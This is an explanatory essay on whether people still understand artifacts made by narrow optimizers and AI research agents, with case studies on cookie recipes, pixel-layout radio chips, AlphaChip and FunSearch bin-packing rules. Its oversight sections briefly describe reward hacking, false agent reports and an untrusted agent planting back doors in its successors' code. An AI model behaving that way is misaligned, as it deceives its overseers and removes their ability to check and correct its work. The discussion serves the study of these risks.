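# Do people who direct narrow research optimizers still understand what gets built?

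## What it means to understand a machine-made result

A narrow research optimizer only searches for the candidate that scores best on a measure people have fixed. The candidates may be chip layouts, computer programs, mathematical constructions or, in one case below, cookies. A research agent is an AI system that chooses its own steps over a long task, from idea to experiments to write-up. Both return an artifact (the program, design, proof or paper at the end of the work) that the people who asked for it must partly take on trust. How much those people still understand depends on what "understand" means, since the word covers several things that a person can have separately.

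### The search loop, and what an agent adds

Nearly every narrow optimizer runs some version of the same loop. The system proposes a candidate, and an evaluator, which may be a program, a simulation or a physical test, scores it. The system keeps the candidate if it beats the best so far. Most of the method's appeal is that it needs no theory of the problem. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Google Vizier*, a paper on Google's in-house optimizer, that any sufficiently complex system acts as a black box once it becomes "easier to experiment with than to understand".

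Google staff once used Vizier to design a chocolate chip cookie. Golovin (2017) describes the process in *The makings of a smart cookie*. Vizier proposed a first recipe, the team baked it, colleagues scored it against store-bought cookies, and the team entered the score to get the next recipe. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, the technical account by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, reports 144 experiments, 90 at Google's Pittsburgh office and 54 at its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Vizier keeps every score, including the bad ones, and fits a statistical model that predicts a score for any recipe x, with a margin of uncertainty. It then proposes the recipe with the largest expected improvement, which is the average, under the model, of max(0, f(x) − best score so far), where f(x) is the recipe's true score. The rule favors recipes with high predicted scores, and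 also recipes unlike any the team has baked, since an uncertain recipe might turn out very well.

People did everything else. Two tasters complained that a five-point scale was too coarse, so the team moved to seven points. When the recipes seemed to be settling down, the team widened the search instead of refining them, adding orange extract and later cayenne pepper. A research agent makes decisions like these itself. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide research on AI systems into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results. An optimizer does a small part of this work, while an agent can do all of it. The people in charge then receive an artifact and a conclusion that both depend on a series of choices they did not make.

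Optimizers and agents share a weakness because a search favors whatever the evaluator scores highly, even if it isn't what people wanted. Reward hacking means scoring well through a fault in the evaluator instead of by doing the intended task. For example, if a search scores programs on speed but the timer stops too early, a program that postpones its work until after the timer stops will win. Optimizing a measure can also produce unwanted results without any such fault. The cookie team optimized the average rating, but cayenne divided the tasters, so a recipe with a good average could still displease many of them. Kochanski and colleagues rightly call this a limitation of their design, but it is not reward hacking.

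### Four things people call understanding

Checking an artifact means establishing that it meets its requirement, whether or not anyone knows why it does. The cookie team did this and knew that its cookie worked. The best-rated California recipe averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "a very good cookie" and 6 meant excellent. The team also compared the peak of Vizier's model in each round with random recipes from the same ranges. The peak came out ahead by 0.91 to 2.9 standard deviations, though the largest figure rests on only six recipes.

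The team also knew what the recipe did. The California winner's ingredients include 167 grams of flour, 245 grams of milk chocolate chips, 127 grams of sugar and an eighth of a teaspoon of cayenne. Anyone can bake it, describe the result, and notice that the original Toll House recipe of 1940 uses 315 grams of sugar for the same amount of flour. For a program, the equivalent is an accurate description of which steps it takes on which inputs and what it outputs.

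An explanation is an account of why an artifact works, good enough to predict its behavior and to reuse the idea elsewhere. The cookie experiment produced good recipes but no established explanation of why they worked. The Pittsburgh recipes had a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne, while the best amount in Vizier's final model for California was practically none. Kochanski and colleagues suggest that the baking, the people or the setting might account for the difference. The California dough spent a night in the refrigerator, and Pittsburgh tasters came to an explicit experiment among colleagues, while Californians picked up a dessert at lunch. A baker in a third city would need to know which of these mattered to decide how much cayenne to use. Sugar raises a similar question within Pittsburgh, where the recipe at the model's peak had 262 grams and the best-rated recipe had 108, with nearly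 everything else the same. Somebody with an explanation could say whether that difference mattered.

Understanding a result also means knowing the state of the whole project. In Mountain View, the chefs could veto or edit Vizier's suggestions, and the edited recipes replaced the originals in the database. Some of the ingredient ranges came from those edits, and one limit on baking soda came from a spreadsheet error. The team also halved the maximum cayenne, which changes what "better than a random recipe" means, since random recipes with too much cayenne can be awful. None of this is on the recipe card, so a food chemist who could explain every ingredient still wouldn't know it. The team knew it from having done the work.

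### Readable but not interpretable

People can follow a lot of computer code line by line, as they would a recipe. When a search returns code, they may therefore be able to read it without understanding it.

*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) defines a method as interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". In a pilot study, three people answered 21 questions each. They had to assign a new image to the right group after seeing all the images in the groups, a few typical ones, a mix of typical and untypical ones, or a random handful. The researchers recorded accuracy and minutes per question. The sample was very small, and the definition has mattered more than the study.

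Understanding a program requires being able to predict its output efficiently, because with enough time a person can predict the output of any readable program by carrying out each step by hand, and still learn nothing. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly requires that a person be able to step through a model's calculations in reasonable time, and concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) points out that even a complete and faithful account of a model can be unusable, as when someone receives every parameter of an image classifier.

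Researchers also can't measure understanding just by asking people whether they feel they understand. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared five methods of explaining a model's outputs and found that users' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether the explanations helped them anticipate the model's behavior. Only two of the methods clearly helped, each in one kind of test. Such human studies are hard to scale, and some researchers now have language models make the predictions instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can make their predictions without using the explanation being tested.

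Being able to predict a result falls a little short of being able to explain it. A book chapter titled *Interpretability* gives two definitions, one based on understanding the cause of a decision and the other on consistently predicting the result. A regular at the Pittsburgh tastings might have learned to predict scores from the recipe card without knowing what caused them. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) examined packing rules that came out of a search using a language model. They require more than prediction: a reader of the code should be able to grasp why it behaves as it does and learn something new from it. Their version of the Kim test is whether someone would have predicted from the code that it beats the standard method, and the same test could be applied to almost any evolved program.

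### The oversight gap

All of that concerns a single artifact, whereas Chan and colleagues consider the whole process of AI research and development. The understanding they have in mind is closest to knowing the state of the project. They write that an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Someone who rubber-stamps work, approving it without examining it, gains no understanding of the process and exercises no informed control over it.

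Their central quantity is a difference:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to achieve that oversight, and it consists of expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. Capacity does not appear in the formula. This matters because a company can have experts and good tools but leave them idle, either to save money or through negligence.

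Automation could widen the gap between how much oversight research needs and how much people can provide. Results may become harder to follow, for example because they rest on novel mathematics, and errors may become harder to notice. Companies may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. Those who remain do less hands-on work and can lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that lets them see when something is wrong. There is also more to review, because automated researchers work faster than people and produce more experiments, code and decisions. They may also make more errors, whether from limited ability, tampered training data or reward hacking. If AI progress speeds up as a result, each decision carries higher stakes.

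The same change could narrow the gap. AI systems leave logs, written chains of reasoning and records of their internal activity, a much fuller trail than a human researcher leaves. A company can monitor an agent continuously, which human employees would not accept. Automated tools may come to do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and more capable systems may simply make fewer mistakes than people do. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight. (They could also spend it making AI more capable, as Chan and colleagues concede, and so add to the demand.)

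High-level programming languages are the hopeful precedent. Programmers once wrote in assembly, which is close to the instructions a processor executes. Higher-level languages let them write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend, so they gained control even though they gave up detailed knowledge of one layer. Chan and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it depends on a reliable compiler, the program that translates a high-level language into machine instructions. They note that compiler bugs are rare, though some cause subtle trouble. People can test a compiler against the rules of its programming language, but no comparable rules exist for a request in English to "improve the training code". Whoever gives an agent that request has to judge how the agent interpreted it as well as whether the code runs.

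Chan and colleagues found little data on which effects will be stronger, so they propose fourteen metrics. The one that comes closest to measuring the gap is the share of AI-generated outputs that have defects, broken down by how much oversight each output received.

### Three places to lose it

One view is that people who direct an optimizer fail to understand the artifact it produces. The search selects only by score, so a design that people can explain has no advantage over one they can't. The standard example is radio chips that work although nobody can say why. Testing does not solve this, because a test covers only the conditions someone thought to test, and without an explanation nobody knows where the design will stop working. Herrmann and Pallez support this view for the problem they studied. They could read the evolved code, but to make sense of one rule they had to run experiments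 on it as if they could not see inside. The obvious objection is that people rely on many things they cannot explain, and that a good test is enough for many purposes.

Another answer is that people lose understanding because they don't have time to review everything, even if a competent reader could understand any one piece of work in an afternoon. A machine's output grows with the computing budget while human reading speed stays the same, so as the volume of AI-written code rises, approval can turn into rubber-stamping well before any single piece becomes hard to understand. Reviewers who no longer build things also get worse at reviewing them, which compounds the problem. Chan and colleagues describe both mechanisms, among many others, without calling them the main danger. Whether this answer holds up depends largely on whether automated checking can keep pace with the output and whether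 people have grounds to trust the checker.

A third possibility is that little of importance is lost until autonomous agents do the research. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for treating agency as the dividing line. They split agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so taking one away removes most of the risk of losing control. A narrow optimizer has a goal of sorts, as a chess program does, but it covers one domain and can do very little in the world. Bengio and colleagues allow that people might safely operate even narrow agents if the agents' capabilities are limited enough.

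Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals. A world model would generate causal theories and weight them by how well they fit the data and how short they are, and an inference machine would use the weighted theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. In research, the system would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between the remaining theories, and people would perform or simulate them and return the results. This cycle is much like Vizier's cookie loop, but it produces competing explanations instead of a recipe.

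Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about control, but their argument also applies to understanding. An optimizer may return a baffling result, but people chose the measure and can run the test again. An agent also reports what it did and why, and if that report is false, people have lost their usual way of finding out. In the worst case they describe, an untrusted agent helps design its successors and proposes code with back doors that its builders cannot detect. Removing agency would not by itself make results understandable. Bengio and colleagues expect that even the non-agentic system they propose, Scientist AI, will generally give uninterpretable answers when it is being more precise, much like a physicist's intuition about how water flows, unless the user keeps asking for more detail. The system was only a plan in 2025, and researchers had tried its underlying inference methods only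 on short theories in particular domains.

The three answers lead to different verdicts on the cookie team. If the problem is unexplained artifacts, the team already had it in Pittsburgh, where nobody could say why the winning recipe won. If the problem is overloaded reviewers, the team was fine with 144 recipes, because people could bake and taste every one, but would have struggled with 144,000. If the problem is agency, the number of recipes hardly matters as long as people still choose the ingredients, the rating scale and what to try next.

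## Radio chips and processor layouts designed by search

Phones, car radars and satellites use radio-frequency chips to send and receive signals. Transistors amplify the signals, but the shape of the metal between them also matters, because at high frequencies a bend or a gap changes how much of a signal gets through and how much bounces back. Engineers traditionally pick coils, lines and capacitors from a library of familiar shapes, simulate them, adjust them and try again. In inverse design, the engineer specifies the performance and a computer searches for a geometry that delivers it.

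### Flipping pixels

Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, works on inverse design with his professor, Hossein Hashemi. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a simple search loop. The program divides the chip layout into a grid of tiny pixels on up to seven stacked layers, where each pixel either holds metal or doesn't. It starts from a shape an engineer would recognize, such as a spiral, flips a pixel at random, and runs a full simulation of the result. It keeps the flip if the circuit performs better and undoes it otherwise. After thousands of trials, the spiral looks something like a QR code.

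A single component can have 10^324 possible layouts, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Since n on/off pixels allow 2^n layouts, reaching 10^324 takes about 1,076 pixels. Seven layers of roughly 12 by 13 pixels would be enough.

Thousands of trials can't establish that a design is optimal, although Gruet writes that the program continues until it finds the best possible design. Confirming that no single flip would improve a finished layout takes about 1,076 simulations, and trying every pair of flips would take about 578,000. A search that keeps only improvements can also get stuck when two flips would improve the layout together but either alone would make it worse. This hardly matters for engineering, because a chip only has to beat the available alternatives.

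The method makes random changes to a layout and scores the results. It doesn't use a neural network, and Chenna estimates that generating enough training data for one would take several decades. It also isn't an agent, since people decide what the circuit is for and restrict the search to layouts that existing factories can make. So if nobody understands the resulting circuit, random changes and scoring were enough to cause that.

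Tower Semiconductor has manufactured the chips with its standard processes. Gruet reports power amplifiers with over 30% efficiency, meaning that the signal power they add is over 30% of the electrical power they draw. *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*, whose description matches hers, reports prototypes that work in the W band, around 75 to 110 GHz. Their peak output is more than 17.3 dBm, or about 54 milliwatts, from an area under 0.08 square millimeters.

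*MIM Capacitor-Assisted Inverse Design of Nonintuitive Amplifiers* describes a related method in which the search can also place capacitors inside the pixel layout. The method produced a low-noise amplifier, which boosts faint incoming signals. The amplifier uses 26 milliwatts of power, and its measured gain multiplied by its bandwidth exceeds 1 THz. It is also unconditionally stable, so it will not oscillate whatever passive load an engineer connects to it.

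Chenna says of the layouts that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work". Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says he can't explain why his student's designs are better than his own. Both understand the underlying physics, and the simulator can calculate what any given arrangement of metal will do. But they lack a shorter explanation, in which one patch acts as a capacitor and another path as a coil, that would let an engineer predict the effect of a change without running the simulation again.

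### A neural network in place of the simulator

Simulation is the slow step, and in December 2024 a Princeton University group including Emir Ali Karahan and Kaushik Sengupta published a way to do less of it in *Nature Communications*. James (2025), in *Princeton Leverages AI to Take On the Legwork of Wireless Chip Design*, explains that they trained a convolutional neural network, a type often used for images, to predict how a metal pattern will interact with electromagnetic waves. A genetic algorithm then searches for a good pattern by starting from random structures, keeping the better ones, and combining and altering them to make new candidates. Because the network scores each candidate almost instantly, designs that once took weeks now take minutes.

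A fast search through thousands of candidates brings a new risk, because it tends to pick out the ones that the network overrates. The network can be accurate on average and still be wrong about the winner, so somebody has to check the winner by other means. The Princeton team had its designs manufactured and tested them, including a broadband amplifier built around asymmetrical structures with three connections, and James reports strong performance. These tests confirm the network's predictions for the designs that the team built, but they don't show that it is reliable for every pattern a later search might find. According to an article in Electronics For You, Sengupta has said that the AI sometimes produces flawed arrangements along with efficient ones, and that people have to catch the flawed ones.

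*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design* (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process on a circuit board. The team simulated 100,000 of the about 10^51 patterns possible on a 13-by-13 pixel grid, then rotated and mirrored them to get 400,000 training examples. Training a neural network on these took eight hours on one graphics card, and its mean error on patterns held back from training was 3.2%. A genetic algorithm then used the network to design a filter to pass low frequencies and block high ones. The team built the filter, and its measured performance closely matched the simulation. It passes signals up to 7 GHz with little loss, and above 9.5 GHz it lets through less than a hundredth of the power.

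Other groups build some physics into the network so it needs less data. *A D-Band InP Power Amplifier Featuring Fully AI-Generated Passive Networks* reports a prediction error under 0.5 dB at 130 GHz with this approach.

Sengupta's group has since added reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarizes the article he wrote for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2026. A diffusion model now produces a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes, and the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* more cautiously reports that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs and sometimes outperformed them.

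### Living without an explanation

If a chip comes back from the factory with its best frequency shifted, an engineer who used a conventional layout can guess which coil is too long. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) says there is no established method for diagnosing or fixing the problem in a pixel layout. Running the search again may not help, because if the simulator failed to capture something about the real chip the first time, it will probably fail to capture it again.

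Adapting a design is less of a problem, because the search can start over with a new specification. Gruet puts the time at days to two weeks, compared with six months to a year for an expert team working by hand. An engineer who understands a coil can resize it for another frequency, while a pixel layout has no obvious part to resize, but reusing a design matters less when a new one takes so little time. The drawback is that engineers may learn little more from designing ten chips this way than from designing one.

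Engineers also have a harder time knowing where an unexplained design will fail. They can test some of this by simulating slightly wider or narrower metal and checking whether the performance holds up. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that inverse-designed microwave devices keep performing well despite small variations in manufacturing. That is reassuring about the variations people know to expect, but less so about problems they don't anticipate, such as an unplanned interaction with a neighboring component.

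Passive metal, however, is among the easiest designs to check. It has no transistors or memory, and doubling the input signal doubles the output. Engineers can therefore measure how much signal each connection reflects and transmits at every frequency in the band, and those measurements fully describe how the metal will affect the rest of the circuit at those frequencies. Few computer programs can be checked this thoroughly, because they usually have far too many possible inputs to test. The complete amplifier is harder to check than its metal because transistors behave differently at different signal strengths, but engineers have long experience measuring amplifiers, and their methods don't depend on who or what designed the circuit.

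### Explaining the layouts afterwards

Measurements at the connections show what a layout does but not how it does it. Zhou and colleagues tried to learn how their filter works by scanning it with a small glass probe. The probe contains a crystal that changes the polarization of light according to the strength of the surrounding electric field, so it can map the field without disturbing the circuit much. The team took a reading every 0.45 millimeters, half the width of a pixel.

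At frequencies the filter passes, the map shows a continuous path from input to output, much like an ordinary transmission line. Some of the path's pixels touch only at the corners. A gap one pixel wide surrounds the path, and the researchers think the metal beyond it may slow the wave down. Near the cutoff frequency, standing waves appear, similar to those in a conventional coupled-line filter. Above the cutoff, the field stays near the input and little power reaches the output.

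So the search seems to have rediscovered parts of the textbook without starting from them. But the explanation is partial. Zhou and colleagues write that the patterns "somewhat correspond" to conventional behavior, and hedge most of the mechanisms with "likely" or "may". They didn't remove the outer pixels to see whether the wave sped up, which would have been a good test of their account. They also scanned only one filter with a single layer of patterned metal, which is much easier to study than a seven-layer chip.

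Zhou and Sengupta (a different Zhou) asked a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to interpret the layouts. They gave it each layout as a grid of text characters, along with reference values for simple shapes, and turned off all its tools. The model had to propose an equivalent circuit, a network of familiar components that should behave like the metal, and predict the layout's impedance at frequencies from 20 to 100 GHz. Impedance determines how well the layout passes power to whatever comes next. The researchers then compared the model's answers with a full simulation.

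The model traced the main connections correctly in all 22 layouts, though it overlooked one isolated tile. Its impedance predictions for eight optimized layouts had an average error of 0.30, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Guessing a standard 50 ohms every time would give 0.76. The model placed features about 16% too low in frequency. It was worse at recognizing a layout's purpose. Its estimate of the intended frequency was within 15% for all three 80 GHz designs but for none of the five 40 GHz designs.

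Zhou and Sengupta simulated the circuits that the model had proposed to test whether it used them to make its predictions. The predictions were fairly close to what the circuits would do, and most of the error came from circuits that didn't quite match the metal. The model did better on random layouts, with an average error of 0.15, which suggests that it wasn't merely recognizing typical designs.

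The repair test is more impressive. The researchers chose seven layouts that had failed to meet their specifications and let the model change at most twelve tiles and run five simulations on each. In one layout, the model identified a block of metal as a plate connected only to ground. It proposed changing two tiles to disconnect the plate from ground and attach it to the signal path, and predicted that the loss would fall from 0.799 dB to 0.42 dB. The simulated loss was 0.456 dB. All seven layouts improved, and five met their specifications.

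Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the model's repairs with an ordinary search given the same twelve tiles and five simulations, so it is unclear how many of the repairs needed an explanation of the circuit. The first edits are better evidence because the model made them before seeing any simulation of its own changes. All seven also improved the layout, although only two met the specification. The most likely reason for the improvements seems to be that the model had a working explanation of the circuit. That explanation was less reliable at 80 GHz, where the model predicted only about three quarters of the actual loss.

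Readings took a median of 16 minutes and cost a median of $2.20, so engineers could afford to ask for an explanation of every layout they plan to manufacture. To understand the chip, they would still have to read the explanation and check it against a simulation. The tests covered only single-layer layouts.

Engineers can instead ask for a more familiar layout from the start. According to Electronics For You, the Princeton system has one setting that produces designs closer to conventional ones, which are easier to analyze and debug, and another for maximum performance. Whether engineers use the first setting will depend on how much performance its designs give up.

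An AI agent may produce a chip that is easier to understand than one produced by a simple search. *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026) describes an agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that operates standard chip-design software. It designed most of a 240–251 GHz transmitter semi-autonomously, and simulations of the detailed layout give an output of 5.1 to 6.3 dBm. The parts include a Colpitts oscillator, a frequency doubler and a bowtie antenna, all of which a radio engineer would recognize. This counts against the view that people stop understanding the artifact once agents take over. The agent made many more decisions than Chenna's pixel-flipper, and people may not know why it made them, but they have a much better chance of understanding the transmitter.

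### AlphaChip and the disputed score

People can see where Google's AlphaChip places components on a chip, but they disagree about whether the layouts are good.

A processor contains large blocks, called macros, many of which are memories, and a great many small logic cells. Macro placement means deciding where the large blocks go. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It first trains on blocks from earlier chips, a stage called pre-training. A neural network that represents the connections between components helps it apply what it has learned to new blocks.

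Quality ultimately means that the wires fit, that signals arrive in time for each tick of the chip's clock, and that the chip doesn't use too much power. Measuring these properly requires the later stages of chip design, which are far too slow to run for every layout a search considers. AlphaChip therefore optimizes a proxy, a quick estimate that stands in for the real goal. In the version Google published in *Nature* in 2021, it has three parts:

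proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly components are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts. The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each group of points that must be connected and adding the rectangle's height to its width.

Short wires generally help with both speed and power. But a chip can only run as fast as its slowest important path allows, so one long wire in the wrong place can make a layout too slow even when its total wire length is short. Crowded wiring also causes detours, which the rectangles used to estimate wire length don't include. A layout with a good proxy score is therefore worth taking through the remaining design stages, where engineers can find out how well it performs.

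Google DeepMind claims that AlphaChip takes hours to produce chip layouts that match or beat those human experts produce in weeks or months. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and in its Axion processors. The company also reports that AlphaChip's TPU layouts have shorter wires than its human design team's, and that the chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own use.

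Critics have compared AlphaChip with other software. Andrew Kahng, Chung-Kuan Cheng and their students at the University of California, San Diego, spent about a year trying to reproduce the method from the code Google had released, and published a critical assessment in 2023. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports a comparison by Patrick Madden of Binghamton University, based on their results. Averaged over 18 chips, the Google method needed 35% more wiring than RePlAce, an academic program. Simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that sometimes accepts a worse layout to escape a dead end, needed 17% more than RePlAce. Igor Markov, another critic, compared running times from the San Diego work. Google's released code took 32.31 hours, simulated annealing took 12.5 hours, and a commercial tool from Cadence took three minutes.

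AlphaChip's developers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not run the method as *Nature* described it. The group skipped pre-training, so the system couldn't learn from earlier chips. The group also used a twentieth as many processes gathering training experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training before the results had settled. The developers also said the test chips were unrepresentative of modern ones.

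If this is right, Madden's 35% applies to a weakened version of AlphaChip. The objection about pre-training is the most serious, because learning from earlier chips is supposed to be the method's main advantage. But the developers' reply doesn't show that the full version would beat Cadence. Google's published comparison for its own chips is with its human design team, and AlphaChip could beat that team and still lose to Cadence. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and received none. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the magazine that outsiders can't say the claims are wrong but haven't been able to verify them.

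How much of the work AlphaChip does is also disputed. A reader commenting below the article objects that Google used a commercial tool to produce an initial placement and did not disclose this at first. Google later published a test meant to show that the initial placement mattered little. The commenter replies that the test covered a single new design, which was only about 24% full, so almost any method might do well on it, and that the San Diego group had found that results depended strongly on the starting point.

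The use of AlphaChip's layouts in real products is decent evidence that they are good enough to manufacture. It is much weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, since outsiders can't see what another tool would have done with the same blocks. To settle that, someone would have to run the complete method and its rivals on the same public designs, take every layout through the later design stages, and compare timing and power as well as wire length.

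A newer case is Frostbite, a processor design by AI agents that a startup announced in November 2026. It shows how much the choice of test can matter, even when the people in charge are careful. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core that executes instructions in order. On the 15 programs the agents did not use for tuning, the figure falls to 3.83, about a sixth lower. Both figures come from tests before manufacture, so they have not been confirmed by physical measurements, as the performance of Chenna's amplifiers has.

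## Bin-packing rules evolved by a language model

FunSearch produces short computer programs instead of pixel layouts, and its inventors say one advantage is that the programs are readable. Herrmann and Pallez tested this claim on FunSearch's rules for packing items into bins.

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Companies face versions of this when they cut materials or assign jobs to computers. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone sees the next.

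A program for the online problem usually scores every bin that has enough room for the item, then puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The standard rules are simple. FirstFit picks the first bin with enough room, and BestFit picks the fullest bin that can still hold the item. BestFit does well in practice, so new rules are usually compared with it.

### How FunSearch evolves a program

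*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator. People write the evaluator and a program skeleton. For bin packing, the skeleton contains the loop that puts each item in the highest-scoring bin. FunSearch rewrites only the short function that computes the scores, starting from BestFit.

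At each step, FunSearch picks two earlier programs from its database and labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. It gives both to the language model, followed by the heading of an empty version 2, and the model fills in the rest. The evaluator runs the new program on sample problems. FunSearch discards the program if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. A program is more likely to appear in later prompts if it scores higher or is shorter. To avoid getting stuck on one idea, FunSearch keeps several separate populations. Every four hours it erases the worse half of them and restarts each erased population from a good program in the other half. The published results took on the order of a million samples from Codey, a fast code-writing model.

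This is still a narrow optimizer, and no step in the loop examines why a program did well. But it makes better guesses than a program that flips pixels at random, because the language model was trained on a great deal of human code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model doesn't use much context about the problem, but the model does matter. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a test on a mathematical problem in which random edits replaced the model. The search stalled well short of the model's results, even after more than 50 million programs.

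The evolved bin-packing rules were clearly better than BestFit, especially on long sequences. On benchmark problems with 120 items, BestFit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. With 1,000 items, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%. With 100,000 items from a different distribution, they were 3.79% and 0.03%.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also wrote that FunSearch "outputs programs that tend to be interpretable". They mean that the programs are clearly easier to read and understand than the lists of numbers that many other searches return, which is a fairly low standard for understanding.

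Their best evidence comes from pure mathematics. FunSearch had evolved a program that builds an admissible set, a collection of vectors that mathematicians use to construct large sets of points with no three in a line. To understand the program, the team evolved it further with a small penalty for giving high priority to vectors that turned out not to belong in the set. The new version was longer but clearer. It treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and the team confirmed that cycling the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then had FunSearch search only for sets with this symmetry. It found much larger ones, and these improved a lower bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202. The symmetry isn't a full account of why the program works, but people did get an idea out of the code and reuse it. (In a later case, mathematicians explained an evolved program about hypercubes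 within days.)

### c12, which people could explain

For bin packing, Romera-Paredes and colleagues briefly described the general strategy but gave no detailed analysis. Herrmann and Pallez provided one, starting with c12, the best rule for the benchmark problems. In these problems, each bin holds 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100.

Suppose an item of 60 arrives, and the bins have 75, 100 and 150 units free. BestFit puts the item in the bin with 75 free, which leaves a gap of 15. No item is smaller than 20, so nothing can fit in that gap.

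c12 scores each bin by the gap the item would leave:

| Gap left by the item | c12's score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 5 | 2 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 |
| 8 to 21 | 0.9 to 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

In the example, the gaps would be 15, 40 and 90, which give scores of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. The last two bins tie, so the item goes into the earlier one, which has 100 free.

c12 has now left two partly filled bins, with 75 and 40 units free. BestFit would have left one bin that is closed for good and another with 100 free. c12's choice pays only if suitable items turn up later. An item of 68 to 75 would fill the first bin to within 7 units, and an item of 33 to 40 would do the same for the second. Each range covers about a tenth of all items, so with hundreds still to come, both bins have a good chance of a close match, even though other bins compete for the same items. If only a few more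 items arrive, the two spaces will probably stay empty and c12 will have wasted more room than BestFit.

Herrmann and Pallez found this pattern. Over 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, c12 beat BestFit by 2.0% on average, but it did worse on sequences of fewer than 90 items.

They also found that much of the code does nothing. A bin that would have a gap of 8 to 21 always scores lower than an empty bin, and an empty bin is always available, so it makes no difference whether the gap scores 0.9 or 0.98. Removing five of the eleven branches leaves something close to a rule that is easy to remember: use BestFit if the gap would be under 7, and otherwise use FirstFit among the bins where the gap would be over 21. This simplified rule used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of the tests, and differed by one bin in the rest.

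Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that the evolved rules choose the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing is likely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez made this description precise and worked out when the strategy works well.

Shorter code would not necessarily have made this easier. The FunSearch supplement includes a rule of only a few lines for the same problems, which does slightly worse than c12. For each bin, it calculates 1.56 × free space − item size − 4 × log(free space) + 0.16. If the result is larger than the item size, the rule replaces it with 0.56 times the item size. It then picks the bin with the lowest number. Given the item of 60, it also chooses the bin with 100 free. Checking every possible bin for that item shows that the rule accepts gaps of up to 10 and avoids gaps of 11 to 28. Neither limit appears in the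 code, and both change with the size of the item.

### c14, which they had to test like a black box

c14 is FunSearch's best rule for bins that hold 100 units and items drawn from a Weibull distribution, in this case one where most items are medium-sized and very few are small. It starts by computing this score for each bin:

f(s, b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

Here, s is the size of the item, b is the free space in the bin, and c is the largest free space in any bin, which is 100 as long as any bin is empty. For nearly all items, f gets smaller as the bin gets emptier. The next line of code makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. With only these two steps, c14 would choose a perfect fit if one existed and otherwise open a new bin, which would be a terrible rule.

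The last step takes each bin's score and subtracts the score of the bin before it in the list. There is no obvious reason for this, since a bin's neighbor in the list doesn't affect how well the item fits.

Because of the last step, c14's choice can depend on the order of the bins. In one example, an item of 50 arrives when three bins have 60, 80 and 100 units free, in that order. The bin with 100 free is empty. Before the last step, their scores are −33.5, −10.6 and −4.1. Subtracting the preceding bin's score raises the second bin to 22.9 and the third to 6.5, so the item goes into the bin with 80 free. If the first two bins trade places, the bin with 80 free stays at −10.6, the one with 60 free rises to −22.9, and the empty bin rises to 29.4, so c14 opens a new bin.

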